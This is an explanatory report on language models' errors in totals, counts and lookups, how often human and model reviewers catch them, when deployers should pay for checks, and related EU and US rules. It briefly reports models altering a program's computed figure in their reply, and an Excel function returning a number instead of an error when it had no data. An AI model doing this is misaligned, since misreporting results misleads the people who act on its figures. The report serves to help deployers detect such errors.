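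The log should show that the program read the values from the file or database, rather than using numbers the model copied into the code. People should also check that the number in the reply matches the program's output, because some models change it. Software can prevent this error by inserting the computed value into the reply.

In a spreadsheet, the deployer can click on a cell to see whether a total is a formula or a typed number. Unlike a typed number, a formula such as a sum over a range shows what the total includes and updates when the data change. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build financial spreadsheets, rejects typed results even when they are correct, because nobody can verify whether the workbook calculated them.

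If a vendor provides no log, a deployer can test the product with files of several thousand irregular amounts whose totals are known. Models lose accuracy quickly on long lists, so a product that gets several of these totals right to the cent almost certainly used code. It may not use code next time, because many models decide this separately for each question. For a figure that matters, the deployer needs the log for that figure, and has to check both that the query ran and that its filters were correct.

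## Why do these errors matter where stakes are high, and do reviewers catch them?

A wrong total does harm only when someone acts on it, so a reviewer can prevent the harm by noticing the mistake first. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check values labelled as AI output against the tables they came from. Participants caught 82% of values with wrong digits but only 31% of values that broke a rule about which figure to use. Picking the wrong figure is similar to choosing the wrong filter, which was the most common error in the programs Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for government data.

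### From a wrong number to a wrong decision

In the earlier example of six blood-pressure readings, a model misread 97 as 107, so it took 88 as the first reading below 100. Suppose the readings are hourly and the ward requires a doctor to see any patient whose systolic pressure falls below 100. The model then raises the alarm an hour late. If the pressure had recovered right after the 97, the model would have raised no alarm, and the doctor might never have opened the chart. The opposite mistake does less damage, because a doctor who gets a false alarm will check the readings and see that they are normal. Ordinary care therefore tends to expose false alarms but not missed readings.

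In finance, a wrong valuation can lead to a wrong price. Suppose a fund's companies are worth $400 million, but a model adding up their values skips one worth $40 million. An investor who sells a 5% stake at the reported value gets $18 million instead of $20 million. If the model instead counts that company twice, the buyer pays $22 million. Totals of $360 million and $440 million are both believable, so neither side would notice the error from the price alone.

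Public bodies often use counts to set budgets. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients, misjudging 1% of them in each direction turned a true count of 200 into 216 on average. If a city were instead counting households that qualify for a $5,000 grant, the same error would lead it to set aside $80,000 too much. An undercount would leave some qualifying households without a grant.

A count can also decide whether a person qualifies for a benefit. If the benefit requires 24 months of contributions and a model counts 23 for someone who has exactly 24, that person loses the whole benefit. The same error would not affect someone with 30 months. When a decision depends on a threshold, the average size of a model's errors is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do.

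### What it takes to check a number

A reviewer can check a lookup by reading one record. Other claims take more work, as the table shows for a list of 200 readings or payments.

| Claim | To confirm it | To show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reading at 2 p.m. was 97 | Read one record | Read one record |
| The highest reading was 142 | Read all 200 | Find one higher reading |
| The first reading below 100 was the fifth | Read the first five | Find an earlier one below 100 |
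| Twelve readings were above 130 | Judge all 200 | Find a thirteenth, or judge all 200 if the count is too high |
| The payments total $48,210 | Add all 200 | Add all 200 |

A reader may notice a wrong comparison by chance, since anyone who sees a reading of 150 knows that 142 was not the highest. A single payment cannot reveal a wrong total in this way unless it is larger than the total. Checking whether a total seems plausible helps only with large errors. A finance director would probably question a $400 million fund reported at $4 billion, but not one reported at $360 million.

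Asking the model to list the records it counted makes part of the check easier. If it lists 12 readings above 130, a reviewer can quickly check that all 12 are above 130. Any reading the model missed is among the other 188, and people are poor at noticing omissions. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that inspectors find nearly 90% of errors only when these are typing or pointing mistakes in short formulas, and that they find far fewer omissions.

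According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a model's explanations can make people rely too much on AI advice, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the advice is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking a total that a model has written directly into its reply takes the same work as calculating it. If the model gives a formula or query instead, a reviewer can read the filter without adding anything up, but still has to recognise a wrong filter.

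### A thousand contracts at $34 million

In 2025, a software engineer at the US Department of Government Efficiency used language models to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged. The tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

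The code gave the models only the first 10,000 characters of each document. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica found that the models sometimes extracted an irrelevant number or used an outdated version of the contract. Public databases already contained the correct values.

These were lookup errors, but adding up the values would have produced a wrong total even if the addition was exact. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts come to $37.4 billion. Someone reading the list could easily notice the same amount repeated a thousand times, but someone who saw only the total would not see the repetition.

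It is unclear whether the wrong amounts did any harm. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, but did not trace any cancellation to a wrong amount. The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, said that staff later corrected the amounts and that no contract ended without human review. Staff described the process as opaque, and some could not see who made the final decisions. ProPublica reported that two senators then asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

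Other reported failures in government involve words rather than numbers. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or quasi-official documents.

If wrong totals make the news less often than fake citations, that may be because they are rarer, since organisations calculate important figures in spreadsheets and databases and have accountants check them. Or they may go unnoticed. Anyone can search for a cited study and find that it doesn't exist, but recomputing a total requires the records, which outsiders often don't have.

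Research on spreadsheets gives some support to the second explanation. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines results from intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were already using, 94% of which contained errors. Commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, so the spreadsheets may have been riskier than average, and some errors may have been too small to matter. Even so, the results show that numerical errors can go unnoticed in working documents. To learn how often language models add such errors, an auditor could recompute a random sample of model-written totals from their source records.

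### How many errors people catch

Three lines of research study tasks similar to checking a model's total. Beck and colleagues showed each participant ten company tables of greenhouse-gas emissions, each with a value for a given year and category, and asked whether the value was correct. Panko summarises nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets for errors. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) gave emergency and critical-care nurses a simulated patient with sepsis and planted errors in the medication. The detection rates for that trial come from *Independent Double Checks*, a guide from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP).

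| Error | Source | Share caught | Closest operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits in a value | Beck and colleagues | 82% | Lookup |
| Value from the wrong row or column | Beck and colleagues | 77% | Lookup |
| Figure that breaks a stated rule | Beck and colleagues | 31% | Choosing which records to include |
| Errors in a spreadsheet | Panko | 60% on average | Checking the formulas behind a total |
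| Wrong vial | Douglass and colleagues | 54% by one nurse, 100% by two | Lookup |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | Douglass and colleagues | 9% by one nurse, 33% by two | Calculation |

In the trial with nurses, a nurse could catch a wrong vial by comparing its label with the order, but had to calculate the right dose from the patient's weight to catch a wrong one. Two nurses together still missed two-thirds of the wrong doses. A dose depends on only a few numbers, so checking a total of 200 payments by hand should be even harder.

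Participants in the emissions experiment had the source table and the rules on the same screen as the value, but they still missed about one in five simple errors. The 31% figure is less certain than the others because it probably rests on a single table. Only two of the ten tables had very low accuracy, and one of those contained a correct value that participants wrongly rejected.

Real reviewers may do worse than the participants, because more than half of the scored values were wrong and people who rarely meet an error may be less alert. They may also do better, because the participants were paid crowdworkers rather than accountants. The errors were hand-made imitations of ones that a language model had made in earlier work.

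Beck and colleagues also asked half the participants to correct any value they rejected, and this group rejected fewer values, including fewer wrong ones. Correcting a total means recomputing it, so reviewers could be much more tempted to accept the model's figure. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though it was only £0.75. People with favourable attitudes to AI let more errors through than sceptics did.

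### Inspecting a spreadsheet and recomputing a total

The average of 60% for spreadsheets covers a wide range of results. Panko describes one study in which experienced developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 10% of them found the three hardest, fewer than 60% found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. In another study, inspectors with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but did not find more errors. Individual inspectors who looked at every cell still found only 50% to 60% of planted errors, according to *Thinking is Bad* (2008). That paper and *Spreadsheet Errors* both draw on Panko's collection of results, so they do not independently confirm each other.

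Human inspectors find it about as hard to spot errors that people make naturally as planted ones. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), 33 people found roughly half of 97 natural errors. Two auditing programs flagged fewer than 1%, although such programs had found 50% to 80% of planted errors in earlier studies. Most of the natural errors were mistakes in planning the calculation, and the resulting formulas looked normal. A query that leaves out the condition "invoices only" also looks normal.

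A reviewer who recomputes a total has an easier job than one who inspects it, because they only have to notice that two numbers differ. But people make mistakes too, and Panko puts the error rate for simple actions such as typing or calculating at 1% to 5%. At 1%, someone who retypes 200 amounts has a 13% chance of making no mistakes, so most recomputed totals would differ from a correct original. Summing the column in the original file avoids the retyping, but the reviewer still has to decide which rows belong in the total without copying the model's choice.

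### Experts and AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Training does not reliably prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the doctors advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

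In the trial, doctors offered correct advice from a model scored 84.9% and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained errors, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Diagnosis requires judgement, so the trial is better evidence about trust in a model than about checking arithmetic.

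A threshold decision in pathology is closer to the example of the missed blood-pressure reading. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

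The 38 wrong switches amount to 7% of all assessments, but the rate must have been higher among the cases where one was possible, which were those where the advice was wrong and the expert's first estimate was right. The experts also made that estimate before seeing the advice, which may have reduced the number of wrong switches. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it, whereas a manager who asks a model for a total usually sees the model's number first.

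Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to professionals at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four, and the three with much weaker evidence of bias, tested experts on tasks from their own work. The survey suggests that participants in the other studies had little reason to review the advice properly. This may be part of the explanation, but flawed advice considerably lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan, who were also doing a familiar kind of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

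### When two people check

Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines, and ISMP considers this worthwhile if hospitals use it selectively. Its guide lists studies in which double checks caught between 15% and 100% of errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, draws more cautious conclusions from 13 studies of widely varying quality, ten of them observational. Double checking probably helps in some circumstances, but the evidence doesn't support a single detection rate that other fields could use.

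How well a second check works depends largely on whether it is independent. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who tells a colleague that a syringe contains five units of insulin before asking the colleague to check it. The colleague then expects to see five units. An independent checker works out the dose without knowing the first result. Yet in one survey that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential, and three-quarters preferred to check together. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a signed record of a double check doesn't show that the second nurse checked independently. Similarly, a reviewer who is given a model's report to sign off sees the model's answer first and so expects to find the same result.

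Telling the checker exactly what to look for can help a lot. In a simulation that ISMP cites, nurses caught 15% of cases in which the medicine was for the wrong patient when they used a general checklist, and 80% when specifically prompted to verify the patient's identity. By analogy, "check that credit notes are excluded" should work better than "check the total", although this is untested for reports from language models.

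Even an independent checker tends to repeat some errors. A colleague checking a nurse's dose calculation is unlikely to repeat a slip caused by inattention, but may well repeat one caused by a confusing label, because both of them read the same label. Similarly, someone checking a summary of records is unlikely to skip the same row, but may well misread the same column if it is headed "date" and doesn't specify which date.

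### A second model as reviewer

A second model costs less than a human reviewer, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

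Some of this overlap in wrong answers may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because a wrong answer was marked correct when both models gave it.

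Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. Three judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, according to the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation.

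The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 5% of cases, and the second judge would catch only about 38% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if the errors were independent.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3%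 for the majority vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

None of these studies asked models for totals, where models' errors probably overlap less. Two models that both choose wrongly between two responses must make the same choice, but two models that each skip a random row will usually get different totals. In the list-counting experiments of Ait Hou and colleagues, different models also made different mistakes on the same lists. Agreement between two models on a total of $48,210 is therefore good evidence that neither skipped a row. Agreement on a count is weaker evidence, especially if the count is a round number, because models that lose their place in a long list tend to answer with numbers such as 100.

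Agreement is also weak evidence that both models understood the question. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge made errors in the same places. It lists unstated conventions, which no judge could know, as a possible cause. In the unpaid-invoices example, if both models read 03/04/2026 as 4 March, they would agree on $3,450, but the correct total is $3,700.

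A second model can help catch one model's slips, but not the errors both models share. Suppose, as a rough example, that 5% of requests contain an ambiguity that leads both models to the same wrong total, and that each model also has a separate 5% chance of a slip. One model alone would be wrong about 10% of the time. If a program compares the two models' totals, it will find disagreements on about 10% of requests, which a person can check. About 5% of the matching totals will still be wrong. Adding a third model that misreads the same requests would not reduce that 5%, but stating the date format in the request would remove the errors that come from misread dates.

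## Which outputs should a deployer require a person to check?

Reviewers miss many errors and their time costs money, so an organisation that uses a model (a "deployer" in EU law) has to decide where checking does the most good. A simple rule is to require a check when the average loss it prevents exceeds its cost. With plausible figures, this rule means checking every total that someone will act on, but only a sample of lookups.

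### Sorting the outputs

A deployer should sort individual figures, not whole documents. One patient summary might contain the latest blood pressure, which is a lookup, and the number of readings above 130, which is a count. The deployer can ignore figures that nobody acts on. For the rest, five features matter:

| Feature | Less need for a check | More need for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Lookup | Comparison, count, total or median |
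| Number of records | Ten | Several hundred |
| Source format | Table with one row per record | Notes, letters or sheets with merged cells |
| Distance from a threshold | $60,000 against a limit of $100,000 | $99,000 against the same limit |
| Consequences of an error | Minor and easy to reverse | Serious or permanent |

The operation, the number of records and the source format mainly affect how likely an error is. If a log shows that a program calculated the figure from the original file, the number of records matters much less.

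An error is more likely to change a decision when the reported figure is close to a threshold. Suppose a department needs approval to spend more than $100,000, and a model reports spending of $60,000. The department would wrongly skip approval only if the model had missed more than 40% of the true amount. If the model had reported $99,000, missing just over 1% would be enough. Even a wide margin doesn't rule out a wrong decision, because a single skipped payment can make up most of a total.

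An error that staff can reverse costs less, on average, than the full amount of the error. Suppose a wrong total leads a firm to overpay a supplier by $5,000. If there is an 80% chance that someone notices later and recovers the money with $100 of work, the average loss is 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $5,000, or $1,080. But if an error leaves a patient with falling blood pressure without a doctor for an hour, nobody can undo the delay.

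### When a check pays

Four quantities determine whether a check pays:

- p is the probability that the output is wrong.
- d is the share of errors that the check catches.
- L is the average loss from an error that nobody catches.
- c is the cost of one check.

Without a check, the average loss per output is pL. With one, the deployer pays c and still loses p(1 − d)L on average from the errors that get through. The check therefore pays when

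p × d × L > c.

Here is the rule applied to two outputs, with invented figures:

| Output | p | d | L | Loss prevented (p × d × L) | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1/6 | 0.6 | $500 | $50 | $10 | Check each one |
| Lookup | 0.01 | 0.9 | $500 | $4.50 | $10 | Check a sample |

The error rate for totals is close to that of the best model on private-equity spreadsheets, and the detection rate matches the average for spreadsheet inspections. Neither figure has to be exact. At these costs, checking every total saves money if more than 3.3% of totals are wrong, because $10 / (0.6 × $500) is 0.033. For lookups, the break-even rate is 2.2%. A lookup with a 1% error rate would also be worth checking every time if an error cost more than about $1,100, as a wrong drug dose or bank account number easily could.

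Checking every total still leaves one in 15 wrong, at an average loss of $33 per total. A second reviewer who also caught 60% of the remaining errors would prevent another $20 of loss per total, at a cost of $10. But errors that get past one reviewer are usually harder to spot, and if the second reviewer caught only 30% of them, the extra check would just break even.

Reviewers can also "correct" figures that were right. Suppose they do this to 2% of correct lookups, and each mistake costs the same $500. The average loss from wrong corrections is 0.99 × 0.02 × $500, or $9.90 per lookup, more than twice the $4.50 that the check prevents. Checking lookups would then increase losses even if it were free. A reviewer who finds a discrepancy should therefore check the source record before changing anything.

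### Where the rule fails

The rule works badly for rare, catastrophic losses. Suppose an error would cost $1 million, and a check costs $10 and catches 60% of errors. If one output in 10,000 is wrong, a check prevents $60 of loss on average, so it is worth doing. If one in 100,000 is wrong, it prevents only $6 and is not worth doing. A deployer can't distinguish these two error rates with any ordinary test, so the decision would depend on a number that the deployer can't measure.

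Comparing average losses also equates a small chance of ruin with a modest certain cost. A firm that a $1 million loss would bankrupt shouldn't treat a one-in-10,000 chance of that loss as a $100 expense, and few hospitals would treat a small risk of a patient's death that way. When an output could lead to such a loss, the deployer should decide by the consequences alone. It can require a program to calculate the figure and two people to agree on the conditions independently. It can also limit the possible loss, for example by capping how much money can be moved based on one figure. If no check is good enough, it shouldn't use the model for that figure.

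When an error repeats, L should include the loss from every repetition. If a faulty query makes every monthly report wrong and each wrong report costs $500, a check in January may prevent $6,000 of loss over the year. Even if only 5% of queries have such a fault and a reviewer catches only 30% of the faulty ones, the check prevents $90 of loss on average. It makes sense to check a new query carefully, and to check it again whenever the data or the question changes.

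The rule also goes wrong if the deployer counts only its own losses, because this leads to too few checks. A benefits office pays for the check, but the claimant bears most of the loss when a miscounted month of contributions leads to a refusal, so L has to include the claimant's loss.

Reviewers catch wrong digits far more often than wrong choices about which records to include, so a single value of d can be too high for the errors that matter most. If the wrong choices are also the expensive errors, the deployer should calculate p × d × L separately for each kind of error and add the results.

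### Estimating the error rate

Benchmarks use other people's records and often older models, so a deployer has to estimate p from its own work. It can draw past requests at random, obtain the correct answers independently, and run the requests through the same product and settings that staff use. Reconciled accounts are a good source of correct totals. For text, the deployer can generate test documents from a database, as Roig did.

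If the model makes no errors in n cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. A model with error rate p gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one error. Thirty cases without an error therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 error-free cases.

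The deployer needs a separate set of cases for each operation and size band, because 300 correct totals of ten rows are weak evidence that the model can total 500 rows. Four operations, three size bands and two source formats make 24 combinations, or 7,200 cases at 300 each.

Most deployers need fewer cases, because they only have to find out whether a model's error rate is above or below the break-even rate. That takes about 3dL/c clean cases. For the lookups above, that is 3 × 0.9 × 500 / 10, or 135.

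A deployer usually needs even fewer cases to show that an output does need checking. If a model gets five of 30 totals wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 6% to 35%. Even the low end is above the 3.3% break-even rate for totals, so the deployer can stop testing and require checks.

A single error doesn't prove that a model is unsuitable, but it means a deployer needs about 470 cases instead of 300 to show that the error rate is below 1%. Good models will often need this longer test, because a model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting all 300 cases right.

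The test cases also have to be representative of the real work. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on tidy files but gets 20% of totals wrong on files with merged cells, which make up a tenth of the real work. Its overall error rate is 2%, but a test on 300 tidy files would find no errors. Asking ten questions about one file also gives weaker evidence than asking one question about each of ten files, because one misread column can make all ten answers wrong.

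Once the model is in use, random checks keep the estimate up to date. Suppose staff check 50 lookups a month and find no errors in three months. With 150 clean checks, the rate of errors that reviewers would catch is probably below 2%. Since reviewers catch only 90% of errors, the true rate is probably below 2.2%, the break-even rate. The 150 checks cost $1,500 and on average prevent about $675 of loss, so the deployer pays roughly $825 for evidence that it can leave the other lookups unchecked. The sample has to be random because checking only odd-looking figures would miss believable errors.

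A deployer can estimate d, the share of errors its reviewers catch, by planting known errors in outputs and counting how many they find. If they find 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, though the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Someone must remove the planted errors before anyone acts on the figures.

### Retesting when the model changes

A test result applies only to the model and settings tested. A newer model can be worse at a particular task. For example, Claude Opus 5 has a much lower counting capacity than Claude Opus 4.6. A new reasoning setting, prompt, file template or data source can also change the error rate.

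Users may change the model without thinking of it as a change. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* explains that some subscribers can choose between Claude and GPT models for editing workbooks, or let Copilot pick one. The choice lasts until the user closes Excel, when Copilot returns to the default model. Two colleagues could therefore put the same question to different models. A deployer that has tested only one of them should require staff to use that model for figures that matter, and should record the model with each figure.

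For a quick retest, the deployer can keep about 60 cases with known answers. A new model with an error rate of 5% or more on such cases has at least a 95% chance of getting one or more wrong. Passing this test doesn't show that the error rate is below 1%, so the deployer still needs the larger test before relaxing any checks. Until then, it should check the new model's outputs as if it had no test results.

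Running the same cases on both models makes a comparison more sensitive. The deployer can then look only at the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there are nine such cases, and the new model is wrong on eight of them. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the new model is probably worse.

### Better checks than rereading

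Three checks take less effort than rereading the records and catch more errors.

**Recomputation by program.** Someone who knows the data writes a formula or query for the figure, without seeing the model's answer or its code, and then compares the two results. If the query takes $200 of staff time to write and is used for 24 reports, it costs about $8 a report, less than the $10 for a manual check. If it catches 95% of errors, it prevents $79 of loss per total instead of $50. The deployer might as well then use the query's answer and stop asking the model for that total.

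A **control total** is calculated independently and compared with the reported total to reveal missing or altered records. In the earlier example, the manager wanted the total of unpaid invoices from April. The amounts in all six ledger rows, counting invoices and credit notes alike, add up to $6,450. If the model sorts every row into "included" or "excluded" and gives a total for each group, the two totals should also add up to $6,450. The correct answer passes this check because $3,700 + $2,750 = $6,450. If the model skips row 101, the totals add up to only $5,250. The missing $1,200 matches the amount in that row, which can help identify the error.

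The model lists the row number of every record it counted, and a program fetches those rows from the ledger and adds them up. The program's sum replaces the model's, which removes errors in copying and adding. A reviewer checks whether each row on the list belongs there.

Control totals and lists catch different errors, so they work best together:

| Error | Control total | List of included rows |
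|---|---|---|
| Model skips row 101 | Caught: the totals are $1,200 short | Easy to miss |
| Model reads $2,500 as $2,050 | Caught: the totals are $450 short | Corrected when the program fetches the amount |
| Model includes the credit note | Missed: $4,100 + $2,350 = $6,450 | Caught: the list shows "credit note" |
| Model swaps day and month | Missed: $3,450 + $3,000 = $6,450 | Caught if the list shows "4 May" |

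A control total cannot show that a row is in the wrong group, because moving a row from one group to the other leaves the sum unchanged. A person can see such errors in the list, especially if it gives the month in words. A program can also list the excluded rows that fail only one condition, such as unpaid April entries that aren't invoices, so that the person can find rows the model wrongly left out. In a large ledger, that list is usually much shorter than the full list of exclusions.

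A reviewer can check a count taken from free text by reading a sample, since there is no column to add up. In the earlier example of 1,000 customer messages, the model reported 116 complaints when there were 100. If a reviewer reads 50 of the 116 flagged messages, about eight will not be complaints. That suggests about 97 real complaints among the flagged messages, give or take 12. The reviewer also has to read some of the other 884 messages to look for missed complaints. If 100 of those contain none, there could still be up to about 27 among the rest. Samples of this size can expose a large overcount but can't confirm an exact number.

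### Microsoft's advice on Excel

For about a year, Microsoft tested a worksheet function called COPILOT, which put a language model's answer directly into a cell. Microsoft announced the function in August 2025 but never fully launched it to the public, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year*. Microsoft withdrew it on September 14, 2026, according to its own *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026).

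While the function was available, Microsoft advised users not to use it for numerical calculations, and to use formulas such as SUM, AVERAGE and IF for any task that had to be accurate or reproducible. It recommended the XLOOKUP formula for finding values in a workbook and warned against using the function for financial reporting or legal documents. It recommended the function for summarising, classifying and writing text. The function ran on GPT-4.1-mini, which was reliable on lookups in structured patient records but not on counts. The advice to use XLOOKUP even for lookups makes sense because the formula is exact and costs nothing extra to run.

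Some users asked the function for totals anyway. Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* describes a formula with the prompt "sum the numbers above", which returned 15. Adding the word "all" produced a very different answer. The formula, as printed, contained no cell range, and the function could use only the ranges passed to it, so it had no numbers to add. It still returned a number instead of an error message. Checking the result against a control total would have exposed the error. *Introducing Excel's new Copilot function*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, advised readers to review and validate the function's output, especially for critical business decisions or reports.

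Copilot in Excel is the assistant that edits workbooks and writes formulas. As of early December 2026, Microsoft advises users to avoid it for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, law and medicine, and to verify anything it creates before relying on it. This is broader than the old advice but less useful for deciding what to check, because it doesn't distinguish calculated totals from written summaries. A firm that uses Excel mainly for finance can hardly follow it fully. A sensible compromise is to let Copilot write formulas and require someone to read them, as long as the total in the cell is a formula and not a typed number.

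### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's AI Act and US guidance on clinical software and bank models all leave the deployer to decide which counts and totals to check.

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the AI Act's rule on human oversight as amended in July 2026. The rule applies only to high-risk systems. Providers must design these so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The rule requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

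The act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). Deployers must also monitor the system, manage its input data and keep logs for at least six months, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Those logs could help a reviewer find out how a system arrived at a figure.

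None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the current dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as employment, education and credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery | August 2, 2028 |

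The National Law Review notes that the original date for the stand-alone uses was August 2, 2026. Whether these rules cover a count depends on its purpose. They probably cover counting a loan applicant's missed payments to decide on credit, but probably not totalling a firm's own invoices.

Deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not the system is high-risk. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. Training could teach staff to tell a lookup from a total, but it is unlikely to be enough by itself, since doctors trained to evaluate AI output still scored much lower when the advice was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the oversight rules focus on providers and neglect design and context as causes of over-reliance.

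In the US, software that supports clinicians' decisions isn't regulated as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out. One is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the FDA, which regulates medical devices, issued non-binding guidance on how it interprets the criteria. The guidance is meant for deciding which software is a device, so it doesn't list the outputs a hospital must check.

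The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the review criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for a proper review. In one of its examples, software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours remains a device. A model that reads hourly blood pressures and decides when to call a doctor would probably be one too. The principle is also useful to deployers outside medicine, because requiring human review offers little protection if nobody has time to check a figure before acting on it.

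In another of the FDA's examples, software uses the daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options. The FDA expects the software to show the patient's average and to point out problems such as days with missing data. Any deployer could require the same for averages and counts. For example, "4,000 steps a day, from 21 of 30 days" lets a reader see that nine days are missing.

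US banks have even less official guidance on language models. On April 17, 2026, three regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The new guidance covers testing, validation and monitoring, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. Both exclusions seem to apply to a language model's total of a bank's loans.

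The bank guidance isn't enforceable, and the regulators don't expect to criticise a bank for departing from it. In April they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Until they issue something more specific, the question is for banks "to sort out themselves", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A bank could still follow the guidance's general approach of testing a system before use, monitoring it afterwards and concentrating on the most important business.

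### Checking everything or checking selectively

A policy of checking everything is simple to explain and doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the error rate. It also covers outputs that someone would wrongly have classed as low-risk. But it spends most of the reviewers' time on figures that are almost always right. Suppose a deployer produces 900 lookups and 100 totals a month, with the error rates and costs used earlier:

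| Policy | Cost of checks | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | $10,000 | $9,050 | −$950 |
| Check all totals | $1,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Check all totals and 50 lookups | $1,500 | $5,225 | $3,725 |

Checking every figure costs more than it saves, even if reviewers stay as careful as they would be when checking only totals. They may become less careful, because they would have ten times as many figures to check. If the extra work cut the share of wrong totals they caught from 60% to 40%, the monthly loss would grow from $950 to about $2,600.

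Requiring people to check everything can also create false confidence. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, economics researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is overseeing it. A manager who sees a signature on every figure may assume they are all correct, although the reviewer still has a 40% chance of missing a wrong total.

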